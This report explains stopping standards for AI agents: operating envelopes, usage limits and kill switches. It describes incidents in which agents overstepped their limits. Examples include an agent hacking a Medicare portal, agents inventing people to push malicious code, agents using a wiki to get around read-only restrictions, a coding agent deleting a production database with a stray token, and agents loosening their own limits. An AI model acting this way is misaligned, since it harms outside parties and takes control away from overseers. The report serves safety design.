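# Safety standards for when autonomous AI systems should stop or be restricted

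## What a stopping standard is and what it must settle

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, without a person approving each one. A stopping standard is a set of rules, fixed before the agent starts, on where it may act, how much it may do there, and which events require someone to slow it, suspend it or shut it down. The idea is older than AI. Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when hazardous conditions arise, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) presents these systems to policymakers as a precedent. Motor vehicle law is another precedent, for machines that move among the public.

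Little of this is yet law for AI agents. In the United States, as far as is known, the federal bills that would require a means of shutdown were still proposals in early December 2026, and California's shutdown power was only a recommendation. The British government rejected a "kill switch" amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The European Union does have binding rules in Article 55 of its AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce risks continuously, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The article contains no emergency stop, as TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software executive, points out. Most actual limits and pauses so far are voluntary, and the developers and customers who adopt them can drop them.

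### How an agent runs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a second piece of software, called the harness, connects it to files, accounts and tools. The harness also determines which actions the agent can take, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains.

The model and the harness work in a loop, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) sets out as a short algorithm. An event, such as a user's message, starts the loop. The harness assembles a prompt from the request, the agent's stored memory and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. If the model's output is a tool call (text that names a tool and the inputs for it), the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model,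 which produces the next step. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, uses this closed loop to distinguish an agent from a single question to a model, or from a fixed script that does not adapt to results.

The model only outputs text, and the harness, the software that runs the model, acts on that text, for example by accessing a bank account or an inbox. An operator can therefore interrupt an agent in two places, by withholding the model's output or by refusing to carry out the tool call.

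Every loop also has some ordinary way of ending. *AgentLoop* (2026) lists the common ones: a fixed budget, a boundary in the workflow, or the model's own judgment that it has finished. Software kits for building agents often combine them. In Vercel's kit, according to *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the loop ends when the model stops calling tools or, by default, after 20 steps. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines agents that keep calling models and tools indefinitely because their loops have no effective cap. These endings concern completion and cost rather than harm, so an agent that is doing damage at step 5 of 20 could continue for up to 15 more steps.

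### What can be cut off

Three more terms name things that somebody can take away. Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. They are stored in files, which can be copied. Inference is running those weights on computer chips to produce output, and an agent needs it at every turn of the loop. Hosted access is an arrangement in which a developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests over the internet.

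The most direct way to halt an agent is to refuse its inference requests. OpenAI announced a system that does this, Control Room, in November 2026 and says the system already covers its research infrastructure. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), each research job has an identity number, which the servers running the model check before they fill a request. Once a person or a monitoring system marks the job as stopped, the servers start refusing its requests within 35 seconds. The job's own code keeps running but gets no more output from the model.

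A developer that offers only hosted access can do the same to one customer or to all of them. It loses that power once it publishes the weights, since anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. An operator can also revoke the agent's passwords or cut off its network connection or electricity. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the party with technical control at each of these levels may not be the AI system's developer or owner.

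### Three kinds of rule

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches each one to a purchase order and schedules the payment with the bank. The figures below are invented.

The operating envelope is the set of conditions, tasks and resources within which the agent may act. Here it might cover invoices in pounds that come from approved suppliers and match an open order. The agent might be allowed to use the accounts inbox, the order ledger and one bank account. An invoice from an unknown supplier falls outside the envelope even if it is for only £12.

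A usage limit is a cap on what the agent may do inside the envelope. The company might limit payments to £5,000 each and £40,000 a day, allow only one copy of the agent to run, block it from editing suppliers' bank details, and have its login expire each evening. A £6,000 invoice from an approved supplier is then within the envelope but over the payment limit, so it goes to a person and the agent carries on with the next invoice.

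A stop condition halts the agent itself. The company might set it to trigger after three refused attempts to open a file, or after a burst of payments at several times the normal rate. The agent then makes no further payments, even ones that would pass every other check, because the event is a reason to doubt the agent. The company can respond in stages, first holding the payments, then suspending the agent, then revoking its login. The response should end in a safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does least harm. For this agent, that means no payment is half sent, the unpaid invoices are back in a queue, and a member of staff knows they are there.

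Security practitioners already recommend much of this, though firms may ignore their advice. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular advises firms to give each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it, with permissions for its task alone and credentials that expire. He also recommends routing the agent's tool calls through a gateway that monitors for sudden spikes in activity, large data pulls and repeated permission denials.

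Writing the envelope down does not enforce it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach, including its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. If the login for the supplier account also opens the payroll, then payroll is in the agent's action space, even if the company's policy excludes it. Several of the failures of 2026 involved agents that could reach more than their written limits allowed.

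### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In 2026, agents run by leading AI organisations entered, or tried to enter, other people's computer systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. On 30 July, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that agents in its own runs on the live internet had taken 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Axios'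 *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By then, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The harm was limited. Australian ministers called the impact of the Medicare access relatively minor, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records no evidence of real-world damage. In the worst sequence AISI found, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. It is unclear how common such behaviour is. Anthropic found it in 6 of 141,006 test runs, while AISI found it in 10 of 122. The two rates are not comparable because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and some of its task prompts were faulty. Both organisations also tested without the filters that normally accompany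 a public release.

The incidents are more useful for showing which rules were missing. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access, which was false because of a misconfiguration, and set no limits on where they could look. AISI had not told its agents to stay away from real people. In an episode that began in May, OpenAI's agents were supposed to only read the internet, but they found they could edit a German programming wiki and used it as a message board, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026).

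The Medicare case is different because the portal did refuse the agent. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". OpenAI has described the same behavior in one of its newer models, which often kept trying at barriers where earlier models stopped and returned to the user. Operators could rely on the earlier models to stop, but with a model like this they have to build a stop condition themselves.

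### Three things people call a kill switch

In public debate, three different acts are all called a "kill switch". The smallest is stopping one agent or group of agents. The operator stops running inference for it or revokes its credentials, while the underlying model keeps serving everyone else. AISI did this on 28 July, when it ended every run of the evaluation and isolated the machines involved.

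Withdrawing a deployed model affects every customer at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using its export control powers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, though its other models stayed available. About two weeks later the government relaxed the controls and Fable 5 returned worldwide (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). So a binding order has already taken a model off the market, though under a law written for exports. Withdrawing a model from customers would not have affected the Medicare agent, because OpenAI was running it internally.

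Pausing a training run delays a future model but leaves existing ones in service. In August OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller jobs continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Pausing reinforcement learning can also stop working agents, because a model practises tasks during this training, sometimes with real tools, and a single run can contain a great many agents.

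A legislator who asks for "a kill switch" without saying which of these they mean may get the wrong one. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly argue that blocking an account or an internet address may be enough against a criminal who misuses a commercial model, but that an agent that has escaped its test environment unnoticed may call for several companies to take several broader measures at once.

### The questions a standard has to answer

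A complete stopping standard includes answers to eight questions. A firm can settle most of them in an afternoon for an agent that processes invoices, but several are still in dispute for the most capable models.

- Which systems does it cover? Lawmakers usually single out frontier models, the most capable of their time, by the computing power or money spent on training. The stage of use matters as well. The agents in the Medicare, Anthropic and AISI cases were all internal or under test, and a rule for products on sale would have missed every one of them.

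- Where may they act? The answer has to mark what is out of bounds. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope.

- How much may they do? Caps have to hold for the total as well as for each agent. Ten copies of the invoice agent, each with its own £40,000 a day, can pay out £400,000.

- What triggers a stop? In 2026 noticing took far longer than stopping. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts, in July; the earliest incidents dated from April. OpenAI has since adopted a voluntary rule under which staff who cannot show within 30 minutes that a warning is false are expected to pause the activity.

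- What does the stop consist of? Halting an agent does not undo what it has released. One of Anthropic's models published a booby-trapped software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, until the package registry's own security removed it.

- Who may order it? IT Brew raises the case of an agent inside business software, where either the vendor or the customer's head of technology might claim the decision. Whoever gives the order must know where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Reaching people is not trivial. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal, sent 83 days after the event, sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours before anyone at the responsible agency dealt with it.

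- How does the operator show compliance? It can declare that it complies, let an outside body test the claim, or wait for an authority's approval before it starts. Outside review is weak evidence if the company under review controls it. After the Hugging Face breach OpenAI brought in independent researchers but set the terms itself, and Fortune (2026) reports that they examined roughly one week.

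- What does a breach cost? For the invoice agent, the firm loses its own money and has every reason to care. An agent that breaks into a stranger's system puts the loss on someone who had no say in its limits, so the operator will feel it only if a law or a court sends the bill back.

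## Defining the conditions in which a system may operate

Many stop conditions are signs that a system has left its operating envelope, the set of conditions in which it may operate, so much of a stopping standard depends on that envelope. Car engineers defined such envelopes before AI agents existed, and most proposals for agents borrow from that work.

### The operational design domain of a car

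The engineering standards body SAE International publishes J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, which calls the conditions a system is designed to operate in its "operational design domain". Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, summarise this as the specific conditions under which a self-driving system should function, such as environmental, geographic and time-of-day restrictions. A carmaker might restrict a system to motorways in one country, in daylight, without heavy rain. Good performance under those conditions is weak evidence of good performance under others. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example that a system that is safe on a highway in clear weather is not necessarily safe on city roads or in a storm.

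Defining a domain requires describing how conditions interact as well as listing their permitted ranges. Christensen and colleagues separate the taxonomy (the parameters and their ranges) from the ontology (how the parameters affect one another). A car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed, so a speed and a bend can each be within range and still be unsafe together. Engineers can often write down the ranges quite easily, but the interactions are much harder to specify, especially where they depend on something like weather.

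J3016 is a voluntary standard for classifying systems, but its levels of automation specify what must happen when a condition no longer holds. A Level 3 system must ask a person to take over, and that person must be ready to do so. A Level 4 system must reach a safe state without relying on a person. Both requirements assume that the system can detect when it is leaving its domain. Engineers can fit sensors to measure rain, darkness or speed.

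### From cars to software

Khlaaf proposed the same approach for other AI in March 2023, when public concern was mostly about chatbots and image generators. She objected that auditors assessed a model's general properties without stating where it would be used. A general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess all their risks. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

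Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use and offers five categories for describing that use: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the parts of the system through which harm can arise or spread, such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. There is no category for surroundings such as weather and roads, which make up most of a self-driving car's operating domain. The categories are more helpful for describing people, because Khlaaf borrows a list of nine roles that a human overseer can play, from correcting errors to being a "warm body". In an operating envelope that requires "a human in the loop", the phrase could refer to any of them. Her paper is conceptual and contains no measurements. The categories help an auditor look for hazards, but software could not use them to check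 a running agent.

For that, someone has to define the envelope formally. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, do so for agents in regulated industries. They write the envelope as a tuple, an ordered list, with five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

- Π is the permission boundary, the set of actions the agent may take.
- Σ is the domain scope, the subjects it may reason about.
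- Φ is the set of safety properties, statements that must hold in every run.
- Γ is the set of governance constraints, the regulations that bind its decisions.
- Λ is the autonomy level. At L0 the agent only makes suggestions. At L1 it proposes a plan for a person to approve. At L2 it acts within its bounds and escalates when it is unsure, and at L3 it acts alone and reports afterwards.

The worked example is an agent with autonomy level L2 that screens financial transactions for money laundering. It may flag a transaction, file two kinds of regulatory report and escalate a case, but it is not allowed to approve a loan or execute a trade. One of its safety properties is that it never tells a customer it has filed a suspicious-activity report about them.

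The definition's test treats a run of the agent as a sequence of states and actions. The run complies if, at every step, the action is in Π, the state is in Σ, and every property in Φ and every rule in Γ holds. The test omits the autonomy level, so an agent at L0 that acted without asking anyone would pass. A step-by-step test is also poorly suited to duties that extend over time, such as the American duty to report certain transactions above $10,000, because the report may come many steps after the transaction. Tuan and Sanyal address this by adding a logic with terms for "always" and "eventually" and proposing a monitor that reads the whole record of a run and can pause the agent when a property fails.

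Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of generating tests to run on an agent before it operates, but did not measure whether any agent stays inside its envelope. They generated 1,800 scenarios and counted how many of 125 regulatory requirements these covered. Scenarios built from a structured description of the industry's rules covered 48.3%, against 33.1% for those built from invented customer personas. The lead over the other two methods, one of which was asking a model for scenarios, was not statistically significant. The structured scenarios also caught only 40% of the faults planted in agents, the lowest share of the four methods. An AI model did all the judging. Tuan and Sanyal want 95% coverage before an agent gets a certificate, about twice what they achieved. The software gate that would block an uncertified agent is still only a design.

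Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, offer a second formal version, in a working draft for banks. The lead author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. They describe the scope of a deployed agent as

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the autonomy tier, O the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C the controls around the agent. The domain O includes the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. Unlike Tuan and Sanyal, they require an explicit list of prohibitions, and the bank has to state whether the agent should halt, refuse or escalate when it meets something outside its domain.

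The draft also has a better way of judging autonomy, because it requires evidence of how independently an agent works. If a bank's policy requires a person to approve every important action, but the logs show that the person approves everything by reflex, the bank has to move the agent to the tier for agents that work largely alone. The bank can test for this by adding harmless but wrong proposals to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The draft is a design and reports no results for any agent.

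No law described in these proposals requires an agent to have an envelope in either form. Tuan and Sanyal cite Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026 and classes AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, with compliance due in September 2027. They read it as requiring checks before deployment, but add that such laws and standards don't specify how to test. Hsu and colleagues report that in April 2026 the US federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk. An American bank that adopted such a profile would do so voluntarily.

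### An envelope for the invoice agent

The agent from the previous section, which pays a company's suppliers, is simple enough that its envelope can be defined in full. The table uses Tuan and Sanyal's five parts and adds the two that Hsu and colleagues require. The table's contents are invented.

| Part | Setting for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Read the accounts inbox, order ledger, supplier records and UK sanctions list. Schedule payments from one bank account to accounts in the supplier records. File documents. Pass items to staff. |
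| Prohibited actions | Edit supplier records, reply to emails, open the payroll, create other agents. |
| Domain scope | Invoices in pounds, from approved suppliers, that match an open order. |
| Safety properties | Never pay the same invoice twice. Never pay into an account other than the one on that supplier's record. |
| Governance constraints | Hold any payment to a firm on the sanctions list. Keep the invoice and the order for the tax records. |
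| Autonomy level | L2: pay without approval inside these bounds, and escalate when unsure. |
| On leaving the domain | Leave the item unpaid, put it in the staff queue with a reason, and go on to the next one. |

Caps on the size and number of payments are a separate matter, which the next section takes up.

A stationery firm on the approved list sends an invoice for £3,200, which refers to an open order for the same goods at the same price. The agent finds no earlier payment, confirms that the bank account matches the record, checks the sanctions list, schedules the payment and files the papers. Every step is inside the envelope, so no person needs to review the payment.

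Next, a freelance designer who is also an approved supplier emails a receipt for a £180 train fare and asks to be reimbursed. The agent has permission to pay her, since her account is in the supplier records, and the sum is small. But the receipt is not an invoice and matches no order, so the request is outside the domain scope, and the agent sends it to the staff queue. The company may well owe her the money, but under the envelope the agent may not decide that.

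The third request is harder. A cleaning firm the company has used for years sends an invoice for £2,400 under a new name, with a covering email saying that it has merged with a competitor. The order number is correct and the bank account has not changed. The table does not define what counts as the same supplier, so it is unclear whether this invoice is "from an approved supplier". At L2 the agent should escalate if it is unsure, but if the email convinces it, it will pay the invoice without escalating.

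The company could remove the ambiguity by defining an approved supplier as one whose company registration number appears in the records. The agent would then compare registration numbers, and an invoice from a newly registered company would go to staff. Honest suppliers would sometimes wait longer for their money. The company would also have to foresee the problem, and a merger is only one of many things that can make an invoice unusual.

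### Noticing the boundary

The third request tests what Hsu and colleagues call "boundary detection". An agent should recognise when a request, resource or situation lies outside its domain and respond as its profile specifies. In their example, someone tells a market research agent to take part in margin calls (demands that an investor put up more money against a loan). The agent should refuse, even if it could do the work.

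To test for this, testers would give the agent tasks near the edge of its domain and beyond it, and try to talk it into prohibited actions. They would repeat the tests, since an agent may respond differently to the same task. They would set a minimum score for boundary detection beforehand, and an agent that missed it would get no profile, however well it did the rest of its job. This rule is sensible because an agent that processes 98% of invoices correctly might still pay anything that looks like an invoice. No one has yet published scores on these tests, so it is not known how well current agents would do.

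One alternative is to take the decision away from the agent. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, would pass every plan that an agent makes through three separate checks:

1. Before the agent observes anything, the user layer compares the plan with the user's instructions, the rules and the user's authority. It approves the plan, sends it back for clarification or denies it.
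2. Once information about the surroundings arrives, the operational layer checks whether the agent is inside its domain. It can let the plan through, restrict it or block parts of it, and if the agent has left the domain altogether it triggers a move to a safe state.
3. While the plan runs, the functional layer watches the execution itself and corrects or stops it.

Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock. The plan passes the first check. The second check blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. It allows the visit to Room 12 because the corridor, though dim, is within the domain at low speed. In Room 18 someone has moved the furniture. The third check detects this only when the robot is there, and sends the problem back up for a new plan. Their main argument for having three checks is that this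 information became available at different times, so no single check could have caught all of it.

The same approach works in outline for software. Suppose the invoice agent plans to pay the morning's batch while the order ledger is offline. A monitor could let the agent read and sort the invoices but block the payments, since the agent cannot match invoices to orders. The third layer carries over less well because the techniques that Bensalem and colleagues describe for it deal with collisions and forces. The nearest equivalent for an invoice agent would be watching each tool call as the harness runs it.

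The design is "assume-guarantee" because each layer makes a conditional promise: if its assumption holds, it guarantees a property with a certain probability. What one layer guarantees, the next assumes. The probability that the whole system is safe is then

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

where U, O and F stand for the user, operational and functional guarantees holding. Often nobody will know the conditional probabilities. In that case there is a cruder lower limit, P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2. If each layer is right 95% of the time, the limit is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 − 2 = 0.85, so three fairly good layers could still fail together on 15% of plans.

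Bensalem and colleagues ran no experiment. Their numerical example uses made-up estimates, and they accept that real values will be hard to get. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, which breaks the assumption of independent samples behind ordinary statistical guarantees. If several layers use the same language model, a single misreading can get past all of them.

### Drawing the boundary from data

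Experts usually write a domain by hand, early in a project. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derive it from records instead. Each record is a point in a space of measurements, such as altitude and airspeed, taken in conditions that count as inside the domain. Their method puts a bell-shaped function around each point, with a value of 1 at the point itself that falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition x, it combines the values from all N points:

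α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded points give values of 0.6 and 0.5 and the others are near zero, then α is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.8. The condition counts as inside the domain if α reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator chooses what share of acceptable conditions it is willing to exclude by mistake, then calibrates on records it did not use to build the domain. If there are also records of conditions known to be outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby functions until all of those points fall below the threshold.

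Tests of the method used synthetic data and a real aviation case. It needs conditions that can be expressed as continuous numbers. An accounts department could apply it to the amount of an invoice and the number of days since the order, but not to the wording of a covering email. A £4,000 bill that arrived an hour after a £4,000 order might then stand out. The envelope also includes any undetected mistakes in the records, such as a run of fraudulent invoices that staff paid last year without noticing.

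Tuan and Sanyal count a requirement as covered if at least one scenario involves it. This works for a checklist, but a domain derived from measurements is a region with no list of items to check, so coverage depends on whether the records and tests reach all of it. Neither approach accounts for how often each condition arises. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) addresses this.

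Wiesbrock illustrates the problem using a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will report an accuracy of 94%. Another who reverses the proportions will report 86%. At the ratio he gives for Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers worked carefully, but neither measured the accuracy that the customer would get. In his view, coverage must therefore be representative as well as complete, which means the tests must include every important situation in the proportion in which it occurs.

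His method starts with a structured list of everything that can occur in the domain and attaches a probability to each option. The modeller supplies simple frequencies, such as how often it snows, and describes dependencies, such as how snow depends on the season. Algorithms then calculate the combined probabilities. He shows how to build such a model for automatic train operation. The cats and dogs example illustrates why proportions matter, but it is not evidence that the method improves safety.

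Representative testing can miss the rare cases that matter most to a stopping standard. Suppose one invoice in 2,000 is a serious attempt at fraud. A representative sample of 1,000 invoices has about a 60% chance of containing none, so the agent could get a perfect score without being tested on fraud. Testers would need a representative set to estimate everyday accuracy and a second set, deliberately full of rare and hostile cases, to find out whether the agent detects the boundary of its operating conditions. Hsu and colleagues' proposal allows for this by setting separate minimum scores, so a good average cannot make up for failing one of them.

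### Whether work in language has a boundary

The approaches described so far work best when someone can measure the condition. The main objection to applying them to general-purpose agents, as opposed to cars, is that these agents work in language, which has no measurable quantity like speed or rainfall. The wording of a request doesn't reliably show its meaning, since changing one word can reverse it and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing.

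Some of the strongest support for the objection comes from people who want envelopes to work. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees that weaken gradually as an agent drifts out of its domain. This requires measuring how far the agent has drifted, and they concede that no such measure yet exists for the meanings that language models handle. Existing techniques can certify that a model tolerates small changes to the characters or words of an input, which is different from tolerating small changes in meaning.

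*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of 240 documented testing practices, which rely on eight assumptions about the system under test. One is that a tester can specify the limits of the system's possible behaviour. Testers need not list every behaviour in advance, but they must be able to divide up the possibilities well enough for a sample to represent the whole. Agents undermine this assumption by choosing their own sources, using tools to change their surroundings and carrying memories from one task to the next. Richard, Frase and colleagues judge that agents weaken all eight assumptions. They reviewed methods and did not test any agents, but their review covers many practices and suggests that the problem is not confined to a few badly written envelopes.

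The objection holds for situations. In practice, a language model usually decides whether a request falls within "supplier invoices" or "market research", whether it is the agent's own model or another one acting as monitor. The envelope therefore depends on the kind of judgment it is meant to limit. Both a language model and a car's rain sensor can fail, but only the model can be misled by a persuasive email.

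The usual reply is to limit actions and resources instead of trying to describe situations. Software can check whether a tool call is on a list, which account it would touch and whether the agent's login allows it, but nobody can measure how far a request is from "invoices". Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Reading and calculating come first, followed by drafting, since a person can discard a draft. Next come messages to outsiders, which are hard to take back, and moving funds, which is irreversible. The last classes are changing permissions and creating further agents, which increase what the system can do. On this scale alone, an agent that reads without supervision is a lower risk than an assistant that prepares a bank transfer for someone to approve with one click.

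The classes are also useful in design, because the company can change the class of an action without changing the model. The invoice agent's tool call to make a payment is irreversible if the bank sends the money at once, but partly reversible if the bank holds scheduled payments until the evening and lets staff cancel them.

The Medicare incident shows why limiting an agent's actions is often better than limiting its subject matter. OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending, so a limit on subject matter would have let it into a portal of medical statistics. A limit on actions, such as reading only what the portal makes public, would have ruled out what it did, provided that something outside the model enforced the limit. Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrower claims, about a bounded mission and about constraints that software enforces as the agent runs,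 once the methods for testing them mature.

Bounding actions has several weaknesses, however. It depends on a full list of tools, and Hsu and colleagues warn that institutions with a lot of old software may be unable to produce one. Listing a broad tool barely limits the system, since a web browser or the ability to run code allows thousands of different actions. Labels can also be wrong. OpenAI's agents were meant only to read the internet, but they found that they could edit a wiki. Several agents can combine permitted actions into one that none of them may take alone, with one retrieving the data, another preparing a transaction and a third submitting it. Finally, the ranking by reversibility excludes leaks and theft of data, so reading files appears harmless even when they are medical records.

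The larger omission is purpose. If the invoice agent's envelope had no domain scope, only limits on actions and resources, the agent would be allowed to pay the stationery firm, the designer's train fare and the newly merged cleaning company, because all three payments go from the right account to accounts in the supplier records. Action limits would stop it from emptying the payroll or paying a stranger, but not from paying a supplier money that the company does not owe. The company therefore still needs a description of the agent's job, even an imprecise one, and a person to look at the invoices that do not clearly fit it.

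## Limits on permissions, spending, time and users

Most usage limits are easier to enforce than the operating envelope around them, because software can count something or check it against a list.

| Limit | What is counted or checked | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The files, accounts and functions that a login opens | The service that issues the login |
| Approval | Actions of a listed kind, such as deletions | The harness, or the service that carries out the action |
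| Spending cap | Money the agent moves, or the cost of running it | The bank, or the company that runs the model |
| Step and copy caps | Model calls, tool calls, agents running at once | The harness, or the servers that run the model |
| Time cap | Minutes since the start, or since a person last checked | The harness, or a login that expires |
| User restriction | The identity of whoever makes the request | The developer, if it offers only hosted access |

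### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a credential that did not match. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent looked for an API token (which works as a password for software), found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company hosting the database. The command deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at the rental firms, which had no record of their bookings.

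Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could use was three months old. Railway has since recovered the data, according to the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

Several limits were missing. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete storage. A person who deleted the same storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent by software took effect immediately. The agent also did not have to ask anyone before deleting the storage.

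Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. In both accounts, PocketOS believed it had set a limit that did not exist.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, calls strict adherence to this principle critical. The non-binding guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude paying suppliers.

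Permissions that are appropriate when an agent is installed can become inappropriate later. The agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Its owner reviewed its permissions only at installation. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's permissions, including the ability to approve payments. The logs look normal because the payments come from a trusted agent. Checking permissions at every action, instead of once at start-up, would limit what the attacker could do.

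An agent given both a narrow tool and a broad one may choose the broad one. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. Six of the models used a broad tool in more than 30% of cases while narrow ones were still untried. The rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to under 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

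The problem got worse when the researchers made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with faults such as a lost connection that had nothing to do with access. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool 5 times at the outset, 13 times after trying one narrow tool and 35 times after trying two. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little once tools began to fail. The PocketOS agent also found a more powerful token after it met an obstacle. Removing broad tools, including stray passwords in files the agent can read, is safer than relying on the agent not to use them.

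### Why a limit in a prompt is weaker

A rule in a prompt makes the model less likely to produce a forbidden tool call. A check outside the model inspects each call the model produces and can block it before it runs, regardless of how the model interpreted the rule.

Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, compared the two directly. They had noticed that an agent that lacked permission to write in a user's home folder got around this by adding the folder to its own list of permitted locations. They tested agents that had a tool for editing their own settings, six of which were limits, such as who could send the agent messages and which machines could reach it. Some requests named the setting to change, while others only described a goal, such as using the agent from a laptop on the same wifi.

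With no protection, the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, loosened a limit in 25 of 72 cases. The prompts worked only against requests in their own vocabulary:

| Protection | Requests naming a setting | Requests describing a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Prompt listing the forbidden settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Prompt describing the forbidden effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Check outside the model | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

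A prompt with both texts still let a forbidden change through in 4 of 36 cases. The external check let none through in 167 cases across the two main models, although the models attempted one in 65 of those cases. The samples are small, with six wordings of each kind of request, and Hossain and Mahmud were testing their own software. They also point out that the check covers a single tool, so an agent that can run arbitrary commands could edit the settings file directly.

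Something similar may have happened at PocketOS. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", which are commands to a system for tracking code changes, but it had deleted the database by other means. Its explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation that isn't true, but it shows that the rule was in its instructions and did not prevent the deletion. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's coding agent had similarly wiped a live database of more than 1,200 executives the year before, despite a declared "code and action freeze".

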